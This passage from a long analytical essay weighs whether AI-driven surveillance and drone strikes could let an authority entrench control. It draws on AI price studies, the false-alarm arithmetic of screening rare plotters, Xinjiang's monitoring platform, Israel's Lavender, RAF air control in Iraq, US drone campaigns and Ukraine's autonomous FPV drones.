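Some studies support him. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching fixed scores on six tests had fallen at rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI's price data end in early 2025, and it warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not continue. In September 2026 David Roodman and Lynette Bye, writing in its newsletter, put the Epoch AI figure at 13-fold over a year.

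*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) counted the tokens each model used to complete a test, because a model that produces long reasoning can be expensive even if its price per token is low. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. The rate depended heavily on the score, and on the science questions it was 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

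Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. He built a price index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusting for each model's scores on public tests. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent, but it did not fall in the last seven months. His data did not establish that the price of a completed task fell, though he says they cannot rule out the 13-fold fall that Epoch AI's researchers reported. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices of the cheapest class of models halve every 1.1 years, or a 1.9-fold fall per year.

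These figures partly measure different things. Zhu measures the whole market, including models that nobody would buy to label camera images. A buyer who wants to label such images needs only the cheapest model that is good enough, which is what Epoch AI and Gundlach's group tried to track. That favours Patel, but labelling a street scene is an easy task, and Gundlach's group found that prices fell most slowly for easy tasks. None of these studies measured the price of interpreting images, so any forecast for cameras is an extrapolation.

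The table starts from $31.5 billion in 2026 and applies each rate for four years.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall in price | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | 10-fold | $3 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower end of main result | 5-fold | $50 million |
| Du, cheapest class of models | 1.9-fold | $2.5 billion |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest scores | 1.7-fold | $3.8 billion |
| Zhu, main index | 1.7-fold | $4.1 billion |

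At Zhu's rate, the cost would fall to $300 million around 2035, seven years later than Patel expects. The delay hardly matters for the United States, which can already pay, but it matters more for poor states and for any government that wants one picture a second or a more capable model. Falling prices may not help a government that wants a more capable model at all. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models of the day was rising between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because they are bigger and use more tokens.

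### A budget for each person

Bostrom argued in 2019 that if monitoring one person through a wearable device with cameras and microphones cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He assumed the $140 figure and gave no breakdown of it.

At $140 per person, covering the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost $1.08 trillion, or 1.2 per cent of that year's world output of about $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The share falls below 1 per cent only if output is adjusted for the lower prices in poor countries. Covering today's 8.2 billion people would cost $1.15 trillion, just under 1 per cent of an output of roughly $120 trillion. If $140 per person is enough, the claim that the cost is below 1 per cent of world output now holds at market rates because the world economy has grown.

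Patel's numbers suggest it isn't yet. At one picture every 10 seconds, the model alone would cost $315 per person, before paying for the device, the sound, the network or any staff. The $140 would buy a picture every 22 seconds. The gap is small, though, since two more years at Zhu's rate would bring the $315 down to about $114, below the $140.

Bostrom thinks that if the system "works as advertised", it could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes and so reducing spending on police, courts and prisons. That is a large assumption, and whether it holds depends mainly on how many of the system's alarms are false.

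### One plotter in a million

If one person in a million were preparing an act of mass murder, a world of 8.2 billion people would contain 8,200 plotters. Bostrom finds it plausible that an even larger share of people could not be deterred from using an easily obtained weapon of mass destruction. A program that detected every plotter and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 8.2 million innocent people, a thousand for each plotter.

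In general, the number of innocents flagged per plotter found is roughly

false-alarm rate ÷ (share of plotters × detection rate).

If one person in a million is a plotter, a program that catches every plotter and correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people still flags about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter (0.001 ÷ (0.000001 × 1)). Because plotters are so rare, someone it flags has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being one.

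Bostrom suggests that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that standard, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. At the higher rate, if police instead spent 20 hours investigating each flagged person, a single screening of the world's population would occupy 82,000 officers for a year.

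Following up with further tests, as doctors do when screening for rare diseases, could help a great deal. If a second test also had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would reduce the 8.2 million innocent people flagged to 8,200, or one for each plotter. A third such test would leave about eight.

Mistakes about suspicious behaviour are rarely so independent. A vaccine researcher buys the same equipment and reads the same papers as someone who wants to make a pathogen, so any test that uses the same records will flag her again. If one in ten of the flagged innocents has a similar explanation, 820,000 of them will still be flagged however many times the test is repeated, which is a hundred per plotter. Clearing them requires a different kind of evidence, such as a visit to the laboratory, which takes people and time to gather.

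Repeated testing also misses real plotters. If each of three tests catches 90 per cent of them and police act only on people flagged by all three, more than 2,200 of the 8,200 escape. If a government repeats the original screening every day, with new random errors each time, it will wrongly flag about 31 per cent of the world's people at least once a year. Investigating all the alarms would then take 30 million officers.

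Leaked National Security Agency slides, which The Intercept published in 2015, give an idea of real error rates. They describe SKYNET, a programme that analysed the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan to look for al-Qaeda couriers. In one test, at a setting that missed half of the known couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of other people, which would be 99,000 of the 55 million. A refined version lowered this to 0.008 per cent, or 4,400 people. The agency had only a handful of known couriers to learn from, so even these rates are uncertain. Journalists who interview militant groups travel much as the groups' couriers do, and one of the people with the highest scores was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who denied belonging to any such group.

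All this is a much smaller obstacle for a ruler who doesn't mind harming innocents and only wants to stay in power. He can start with a group in which plotters are relatively common. If five of his 500 senior officers are planning a coup and a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of the loyal ones, it picks out about 25 loyal officers along with the five plotters, and he can retire all thirty. He can also impose penalties that take little effort, such as taking away passports, without investigating anyone. His mistakes still hurt him, because he loses competent officers and gives the others a reason to fear him, but he needs far less accuracy than protecting the world from a lone plotter would require.

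### The Xinjiang platform

China's government has run such a system in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officials used to access the platform, with help from the security firm Cure53, and published its analysis in 2019.

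The app prompted officials to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided the front door or drove a car registered to someone else. It listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of people for special attention, such as those who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Most of these rules can be applied without AI. Sania and colleagues, who include the platform among their six cases, say that encoding traits that identify vulnerable groups enables authoritarian practices.

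According to leaked official documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese government called the documents a fabrication. If they are genuine, officials locked up two-thirds of the flagged people within days, so the investigations can hardly have served to correct mistakes. Human Rights Watch later studied a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that the vast majority had been flagged for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

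The system took a huge amount of labour. Human Rights Watch reports that from 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor people, about one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region. In December 2017 they sent more than a million to live in families' homes for a week. Some of the work was collecting and typing in data, which newer software could do. The rest was questioning, searching and arresting people.

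### Lavender and other target lists

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said Lavender gave most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

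The officers said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 per cent to be correct and then approved wide use of the list. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The wrongly marked people included police and civil defence workers, men who shared a name with a militant, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. Another program alerted the army when a marked man entered his family's home, and a further system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

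The army denied this account. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence about known members of armed groups. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to make sure it meets the requirements of international law. No outsider has been able to inspect the system, so the officers are the only source for the 10 per cent error rate and the 20 seconds.

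If their numbers are right, 3,700 people were wrongly listed, about 0.16 per cent of the Gazans who were not militants. That false-alarm rate is slightly worse than the 0.1 per cent in the plotters example, yet nine names in ten were correct because militants made up more than 1 per cent of the population. In a world with one plotter in a million people, the same rate would mean about 1,600 innocent people wrongly listed for each plotter.

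Lists like these can also reduce the staff that an army needs. The Maven Smart System combines sensor data and suggests targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using it could process nearly as many targets with about 20 people as a targeting staff of more than 2,000 did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison does not cover how many of the targets were correct.

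## What control from the air has achieved, from colonial bombing to drone strikes

The third premise of the entrenchment argument is that the authority can act quickly wherever it chooses, since a list of targets gives it power only if it can reach the people on the list. Governments have tried to do this from the air for a century, first with bombers and later with armed drones, and their results are the best available test of the premise.

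### Air control in Iraq

Britain took Iraq from the Ottoman Empire during the First World War and found it expensive to hold. According to the historian David Omissi, the garrison had 25,000 British and 80,000 Indian troops in 1919, and in early 1920 it still cost about £18 million a year. That February Winston Churchill, the minister for war and air, asked Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), whether he would take charge of controlling the country. Churchill thought aircraft armed with gas bombs could police it with as few as 14,000 troops in support. Trenchard wanted a peacetime role that would secure the future of his new service. His staff proposed ten squadrons, with soldiers mainly guarding the air bases.

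A revolt that summer cast doubt on the idea before Britain had adopted it. At its height the rebels had about 131,000 men, perhaps half of them with modern rifles, and Britain had to send a division of reinforcements from India. Lieutenant-General Aylmer Haldane, who commanded the British forces, found aircraft very useful for scouting, pursuit and supporting his troops, but denied that aircraft alone could force committed rebels to submit.

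In 1921 Britain went ahead with a plan for Iraq that kept some of the soldiers. *Weapons and Warfare*, a hobby site on military history, lists eight squadrons, four infantry battalions and three companies of armoured cars, and other histories also describe a mixed force. Military spending in Iraq fell from more than £20 million a year to less than £3.5 million by 1925, according to MERIP's book review *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992). Aircraft can't account for the whole saving, because the revolt had pushed spending up and locally recruited forces took over some of the soldiers' work.

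In *Drones* (2014), the historian Priya Satia describes how pilots bombed villages and tribes that attacked British communications, sheltered rebels or refused to pay crushing taxes. Arthur Harris, a squadron commander who later led Britain's bombers in the Second World War, reported in 1924 that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a large village within 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its people. When critics said the bombing was inaccurate, the Air Ministry replied that it worked through fear. The Ministry argued that villagers who saw an aeroplane would assume the pilot was watching them personally, so they would behave even if he could see very little. Satia compares this to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking.

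The pilots often saw very little. They got lost, overlooked whole tribes on the move and sometimes bombed the wrong town, while Iraqis learned to hide in watercourses and behind hillocks. The RAF relied on Special Service officers to choose targets. These intelligence agents travelled among the tribes, mapped their villages and judged when a bombing campaign had achieved its effect. Some tribesmen felt bound to welcome the officers as guests even when the officers told them what the maps were for.

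Historians disagree about the results partly because they ask different questions. Scovill, in a dissertation on the RAF in the Middle East, concluded that air control was cheaper and led to fewer deaths than conventional operations on land or at sea. That is probably true for Britain, but Satia writes that a hundred casualties in a single operation were not unusual, and officials regarded casualty counts as guesswork, so nobody can say whether air control saved lives overall. She considers the experiment a failure because it never gave Britain the complete view of the country that its supporters had promised.

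Omissi's account suggests a more limited success. He writes that the RAF's most important political task in the 1920s was to maintain the power of the Arab kingdoms in Iraq and Transjordan. British aircraft helped Iraq's king, ministers and army against opponents in the countryside, but gave them much less protection against opponents inside the government. In 1941 army officers hostile to Britain seized power in Baghdad, and Britain had to send troops to reoccupy the country. The RAF stayed until 1958, when other Iraqi officers overthrew the monarchy and killed the king.

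### What it takes to keep one drone overhead

The main armed drones in the US campaigns were the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. A crew at an airfield in the region launches the aircraft over a direct radio link and then hands it to a second crew, often in Nevada, who control it by satellite. The satellite link adds a delay of a second or more, which is acceptable for circling over a house but dangerous for landing, so the local crew lands the aircraft. In the second crew, a pilot flies the aircraft and a sensor operator points the camera and the laser that guides the missiles. Crews work in shifts, and the US Air Force normally assigned four aircraft to each continuous patrol.

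Taking the pilot out of the aircraft made missions safer for the crew but did not reduce the staff needed. Satia reports that nearly 200 people supported each Predator or Reaper patrol. According to Air Force figures published by the *Los Angeles Times* in 2011, keeping a Predator in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, while an F-16 fighter mission took fewer than 100. An F-16 returns after a few hours, but a drone sends back video all day, and somebody has to watch it.

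In the mid-2010s the Air Force flew about 60 such patrols worldwide, which would need 12,000 people at 200 per patrol. If all 60 had flown over the tribal areas of Pakistan, each would have had to cover about 450 square kilometres with a camera that shows one house well.

Reaching any place on land quickly would take far fewer drones than watching all of it. A Reaper cruises at about 300 kilometres an hour, so one already in the air can reach anything within 150 kilometres in half an hour. Covering all the world's land at that range would take about 2,500 patrols, allowing for overlap, which would need 10,000 aircraft and half a million people. The United States has never owned more than a few hundred Reapers, but it has about 1.3 million people in its active forces. A rich state could afford to keep an armed drone within half an hour of every place on land, provided nobody shot at the drones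 or closed the airfields. Keeping all land in view would take hundreds of times as many aircraft, even with wide-area cameras.

Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, divide the process of deciding whom to strike into intelligence and approval. Analysts assess how important the target is, an intelligence officer confirms the location and briefs a commander, and the drone's crew may add what they have seen over days of observation. Software then estimates how many bystanders the explosion would harm, and a lawyer checks the strike against the rules of engagement. For strikes outside recognised war zones, President Obama's administration eventually required a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, no feasible way to capture the target, and "near certainty" that the target had been correctly identified and that no civilian would die.

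Officials had applied looser standards before. In "signature strikes" they approved attacks on unidentified men who behaved like militants, for example by exercising at an apparent training camp. As with the automated scoring of phone records, innocent people could match the pattern.

### The campaign in Pakistan

The United States began drone strikes in Pakistan in 2004 and carried out 122 in 2010, the busiest year. Almost all hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a mountainous region of about 3 million people on the Afghan border, divided into seven districts called agencies. US troops could not operate there openly, so researchers can more easily separate the effects of drones from those of a ground war.

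*The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) compares militant attacks on civilians in weeks with and without drone strikes in each agency, from January 2007 to September 2011. It adjusts for lasting differences between agencies and for events that affected all of them at once. An agency suffered 0.88 militant attacks in an average week and 0.68 in a week with a strike. The estimated number of people whom militants killed or injured fell from 2.77 to 1.73 a week, though Johnston and Sarbahi warn that this probably overstates the effect.

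They assume that the exact week of a strike depended largely on luck. Clouds could hide a target, commanders could send the drone elsewhere, or an official who had to approve the strike might be away. If so, the strikes caused the drop in attacks. But they found no dependable effect beyond the week of the strike, so an authority that wanted to keep attacks down would have to keep striking. They describe the benefits as tactical rather than strategic.

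Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, examined the sustained programme and found a larger effect. In the year before it began, the affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. The strikes did too little damage to explain the whole decline, so Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear. Militants who thought a drone might be following them travelled less, avoided their phones and began to suspect one another of informing.

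Other evidence supports this explanation. Captured letters show that Osama bin Laden told al-Qaeda members to stay in their safe houses on clear days, when drones could see best. Jaeger and Siddique found that Taliban violence in Pakistan fell even after unsuccessful strikes, and that killing militants had little or no additional effect. The Air Ministry had hoped for the same reaction in the 1920s, but militants in Pakistan had better reason to be afraid because a drone could follow one man for days and then kill him.

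If drones control people mainly through fear, counting missiles will understate how much power drones give a ruler. Fear is also hard to confine to the people a ruler wants to frighten. *Hidden Costs of Precision* (Irregular Warfare Initiative, 2026), by Aidan Milliff and three colleagues, describes their study of more than 12 billion phone records from Yemen, covering 74 US drone strikes between 2010 and 2012. About 5 per cent of the people near a strike left the area within 24 hours, and over a fifth of those were still away 30 days later. People fled even when no civilian died. After five other attacks in Yemen, including bombings and a factory explosion, only 1.7 per cent left. The researchers think people feared an unseen weapon that might return without warning.

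### Civilian deaths, resentment and relocation

Using data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Raman and colleagues put reported civilian deaths from the strikes in Pakistan at 335 to 636, or roughly 14 to 17 per cent of everyone killed. All such counts are disputed. Reporters depended on witnesses in places they could rarely visit, and Satia notes that the Obama administration counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant.

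Raman and colleagues estimate that the near-certainty rule prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike, and 320 in total. They date the change to about two years before Obama announced the rule in 2013, because officials said they were already applying it by then. But an interview study in War on the Rocks credits better drones, more analysts and more linguists with making the strikes more precise between 2009 and 2011. The stricter rule and these improvements may both have helped, but their effects are hard to separate because they came at about the same time.

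Some residents in that interview study came to support the strikes as the targeting improved. The political scientist Aqil Shah also interviewed people in Pakistan and, according to a review by Butt (2019), found no evidence that strikes significantly increased militant recruitment locally or nationally. People may be reluctant to tell an interviewer they sympathise with militants, so interviews can't settle the question.

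*Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion from Johnston and Sarbahi. Mahmood and Jetter objected that the United States might strike when it expected an attack, or when militants were moving camp and so were easy to hit but unlikely to attack. Either would distort a simple comparison. To avoid this, they used wind, because strong gusts make drones harder to fly but should have no other effect on terrorism. If attacks are more common after calm days than after windy ones, the additional strikes on calm days are the likely cause.

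Mahmood and Jetter estimated that 420 drone strikes in Pakistan from 2006 to 2016 caused 16 per cent of all terrorist attacks there and 2,964 deaths. Anti-American protests and internet searches for jihadist material also increased after strikes. The two researchers say that one strike led to more than four attacks a day for the next week, which would mean nearly 12,000 attacks over 420 strikes. If that were 16 per cent of the total, Pakistan would have had more than 70,000 attacks, several times what terrorism databases record. The 16 per cent figure is more plausible, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect.

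These results may be compatible. Johnston and Sarbahi studied the tribal areas and the land around them, mostly within the same week, while Mahmood and Jetter studied the whole country over the following days and weeks. Strikes could have paralysed fighters in Waziristan, the part of the tribal areas that drones hit most, while provoking their sympathisers in the cities.

Fighters could also move. Johnston and Sarbahi tested for this by counting attacks up to 150 kilometres from the agencies that drones had struck, and found no significant increase. Their test would miss a move to Karachi, more than 900 kilometres from Waziristan. They mention that some militants took refuge in cities, where strikes were politically impossible, and that police arrested dozens of al-Qaeda and Afghan Taliban members in the province of Balochistan after 2009. Bin Laden was living in the city of Abbottabad. The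 United States found him by tracing a courier, and sent soldiers to kill him in 2011.

The militants in Waziristan outlasted the drone campaign. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air power institute, reports that the Hafiz Gul Bahadur Group was already powerful in North Waziristan during the strikes and was suspected of using commercial drones six times between July and September 2024.

### Afghanistan, Yemen and Iran

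The United States controlled the air over Afghanistan for almost 20 years. It used 7,423 bombs and missiles there in 2019, more than in any of the previous ten years, but the Taliban still held much of the countryside. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul nine days later. By then the United States had greatly reduced its strikes under a withdrawal agreement, and the foreign contractors who maintained the Afghan air force's planes had left. Afghan soldiers and governors were surrendering or changing sides, and aircraft could not replace them, though heavier bombing might have delayed the defeat.

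On 29 August 2021 a US drone crew followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, wrongly concluded that the driver, who worked for an aid organisation, was a terrorist, and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. In July 2022 a US drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor as head of al-Qaeda, on the balcony of a house in the same city. The United States could carry out that strike with no soldiers left in Afghanistan, but it could not choose who governed Kabul.

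The Houthis, an armed movement that controls Yemen's capital and much of its population, have survived bombing by several air forces. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia began attacking them in 2015. From March to May 2025 the United States hit more than 1,000 targets, and stopped when the Houthis agreed to leave American ships alone. That July they sank two non-American merchant ships. The American bombing may have achieved a narrow aim, but the Houthis kept their territory and most of their freedom to attack others. They can also shoot back, and Milliff and his colleagues write in the Irregular Warfare Initiative article that the United States lost as many as 16 drones over Yemen in 12 months. At roughly $30 million per Reaper, 16 would cost nearly half a billion dollars.

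US drones also played a large part in the 2026 war with Iran, according to the same article. An earlier war, in June 2025, had tested how much Israel and the United States could do to a large state from the air. Israel destroyed many of Iran's air defences within days, partly with drones that its agents had smuggled into the country, and killed dozens of senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States then bombed three nuclear sites. Iran kept firing missiles until the ceasefire after 12 days, and its government remained in power. Months later, United Nations inspectors still could not verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. An authority that bombs a weapons programme may therefore need people on the ground to find out what is left of it.

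### Suppressing an enemy and governing a population

The campaign in Pakistan had three advantages that the later ones mostly lacked. First, the airspace was open, because Pakistan's government protested in public but did not use its fighter jets against the slow, defenceless drones. Pakistan also let the United States fly some of the drones from its territory until expelling it from Shamsi air base in late 2011. Second, the United States had local informants. Johnston and Sarbahi cite reports that strikes on named individuals relied on strong networks of them, and militants killed people they suspected of helping. Third, the United States only wanted certain groups to carry out fewer attacks and did not try to run Waziristan.

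Drones can reduce a group's ability to fight by killing its leaders or making them afraid to meet. This is *suppression*, and it lasts about as long as the threat does. *Governing* means getting a whole population to do things such as pay taxes, obey courts and register land, mostly without direct supervision. Aircraft can punish a village that has not paid its taxes, as the RAF did, but someone on the ground has to work out what each household owes, collect it and tell the pilots who refused. Even if drones could watch every household, a government could not sustain tax collection by bombing everyone who paid late, because it would kill the taxpayers.

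The premise of fast action is therefore much stronger for some purposes than for others. A foreign power with enough drones could stop a weak country from assembling an army in the open, or keep killing the leaders of a movement it feared. It could not run that country without obedient officials, and it would struggle even to kill leaders in a state with good air defences. A world authority that wanted only to destroy any large weapons factory it found would need less cooperation than one that wanted to rule everybody, but the uranium in Iran suggests it would still need inspectors.

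A ruler using drones in his own country starts with advantages over a foreign power, because he already controls the airspace, has police and informants in most towns, and employs tax collectors. Drones could help him break up a rebellion in a remote province before it spreads, much as British aircraft helped the king of Iraq. They would be less useful if the rebels were his own generals, who might command the drones. With aircraft like the Reaper, he would also need nearly 200 people for every patrol, some of whom would have to watch their fellow citizens for days and then agree to kill them.

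## What autonomous drones and swarms can do

Most armed drones are far smaller and cheaper than the Reaper. Russia and Ukraine rely mainly on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters descended from racing models. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and flies the drone into its target, where it explodes. An FPV drone costs hundreds of dollars and needs no runway, but each one in the air needs its own pilot. Whether such drones would let an authority act quickly wherever it chooses therefore depends on how much of the pilot's work software can do.

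### The pilot's tasks

Software already handles the final approach to a target well. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target and marks it on the screen. The software then keeps the target in the middle of the picture and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one such system, VGI-9, that can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, a tiny share of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Its drone units have since adopted this kind of guidance widely, according to the website Trench Art. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* reports that two Ukrainian companies have begun mass-producing a popular FPV model with the guidance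 built in.

Software can also help a drone navigate when jamming blocks satellite positioning. It tracks how the ground shifts in the camera's picture to estimate how far the drone has moved. The American company Skydio, which has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, raised the height at which this works from 30 metres to 300. A Ukrainian company, ZIR, told CSIS that one of its drones had flown about three miles over a test range without satellite positioning and returned to its starting point.

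Recognising targets is harder. In combat, Ukrainian software can pick out a vehicle or a person from about 1 kilometre away on average, and from 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Earlier versions managed 300 metres. Developers also describe software that ranks targets by how dangerous they are, but CSIS found only basic recognition and tracking in use. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* similarly reported that the Russian and Ukrainian armies were adding machine learning for single, predictable tasks, and that neither had a drone that AI could run from start to finish.

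A drone becomes an autonomous weapon only when software also chooses the target. In early 2025, people still chose the targets in Ukraine. ZIR was working towards a drone that would fly to a zone, search it and attack what it found, but had not finished one. Outsiders now find it hard to tell how far armies have gone, because public information doesn't always establish how much people were involved in a particular attack, as the Turkish news outlet Anews noted in a report on the 2026 arms talks in Geneva. A drone that can recognise a truck and steer itself into it already has the hardware to attack without a human decision, so an army willing to accept more mistakes could remove that decision by changing the software.

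Coordination among drones has made the least progress. CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in Ukraine. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 attacks, usually with three drones at a time. Soldiers set the target area, and the software on the drones determined when each should drop its bombs. This meets the definition of a swarm, though a very small one. Light shows are a poor guide to what a large swarm could do in a war. One computer can control more than 10,000 drones in a show, but each drone follows a path that engineers calculated in advance, and nobody is trying to jam it or shoot it down.

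### What the drones have done in Ukraine

Nearly all the figures on the drone war come from the two governments fighting it. *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) reports that Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council put the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, which is what more than 160 companies could build with full funding. The defence ministry's plan for 2026 was 7 million drones of all kinds, over 65 per cent of them FPV drones, according to Charter97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026), which summarises an article in *The Times*.

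Russia's output is on a similar scale. Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026) reports a claim by Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, that Russian manufacturers can make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, or about 5.5 million a year. Ukraine's defence ministry thinks Russia plans to make more than 7 million in 2026, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026). Both governments have reason to exaggerate, Russia to look strong and Ukraine to get more aid.

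Estimates of the damage measure different things. *Engines of war* reports that RUSI, a British defence institute, attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to short-range drones. The Security and Defence Council said FPV drones alone caused about 60 per cent of the Russian army's losses. In July 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that drones of all kinds accounted for about 90 per cent of the Russian targets hit, and that since January they had struck more than a million targets and killed or seriously wounded 193,500 soldiers (Hodunova, 2026, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*). The ministry calls these hits verified, and units submit video to earn points towards new equipment. Because drones film their own attacks, unlike artillery shells, a count that relies on video may overstate the drones' share. Oleksandr Syrskyi,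 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, says the share also changes with the weather.

If Ukraine used half of its planned 7 million drones in those six months, that comes to about 3.5 drones for each target hit and 18 for each soldier killed or seriously wounded. These averages are crude because some drones only carry cameras or supplies, and many targets were vehicles or other drones.

AI guidance appears to reduce the number of drones needed to hit a target. CSIS reports that it raises the share of attacks that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with companies that sell the software, not from a controlled trial. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without AI, and The Christian Science Monitor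 reported that a Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same range for most units in 2024. The software may therefore only double a good pilot's success rate, while a beginner gains much more. A hit can also mean reaching the tank or trench without striking its weakest point.

Much of the gain from autonomy comes from resisting jamming. A jammer drowns out the pilot's radio signal with a stronger one on the same frequencies. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. If the pilot marks the target from a kilometre away, the drone can steer itself over the last 300 metres without the radio link. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot described a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a tank and said his unit could not have hit it without the extra guidance.

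Another way to prevent jamming is to replace the radio link with optical fibre. Some drones unwind up to 20 kilometres of it behind them to carry the pilot's commands and the video. However, the drone has to carry the spool, and the fibre can snag or break.

A defender can still shoot down a drone that no longer depends on a radio link, or ram it with another drone. Ukraine has developed interceptor drones for this purpose, and British factories are due to build thousands of one type, the Octopus. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that the defence ministry has also certified the Kolibri-i10, a fast interceptor meant for Russian reconnaissance and attack drones. Officials have released far more about production than about how often interceptors succeed, so it is too early to say how much they help defenders.

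These drones have made it very dangerous to move near the front, but have given neither army control of the other's territory. Syrskyi says that in good weather reconnaissance drones quickly find any concentration of troops within 40 kilometres of the front, and that both armies can now advance only on foot. He also claims that Ukraine flies 1.7 to 2 times as many FPV missions as Russia. Even if he is right, that advantage has not allowed Ukraine to mount large offensives.

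There are a few signs of a kind of war in which machines attack without soldiers beside them. President Zelensky said in April 2026 that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the soldiers in it had surrendered. Ukraine also attacked with machines alone near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, but people operated all of them remotely. Drone forces also employ many people. By Syrskyi's figures, Russia's had 101,000 soldiers and planned to have 165,500 by the end of 2026. At Manturov's rate of production, that would be about 33 FPV drones a year for each soldier.

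### American and Chinese programmes

The United States is trying to copy this mass production. Its $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program holds competitions called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly companies' drones against mock targets and the Pentagon orders from the best performers. The program aims for more than 200,000 drones by January 2028, according to written testimony to the Senate (West, 2026). Ukraine could build that many FPV drones in nine days if its stated capacity is accurate. The Pentagon also wants the price to fall from $5,000 to about $3,000 per drone.

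Only 24 per cent of drones in the first Gauntlet flew 10 kilometres. A London company's fibre-optic drone, built on a Ukrainian design, came first by a wide margin. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reports that by June companies had shipped about 2,960 drones and the Pentagon had accepted 1,040.

The second Gauntlet went better. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports 1,858 flights by 23 models, and all 11 models that took the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres. The test included night attacks and jamming, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Reaching 15 kilometres does not necessarily mean a drone hit anything, so these distances can't be compared with the success rates from Ukraine. The Pentagon plans to buy about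 60,000 of the winning drones. At another trial in November, for reusable drones that drop bombs, six of the eight companies were Ukrainian, according to Shephard's *Pentagon's bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* (2026).

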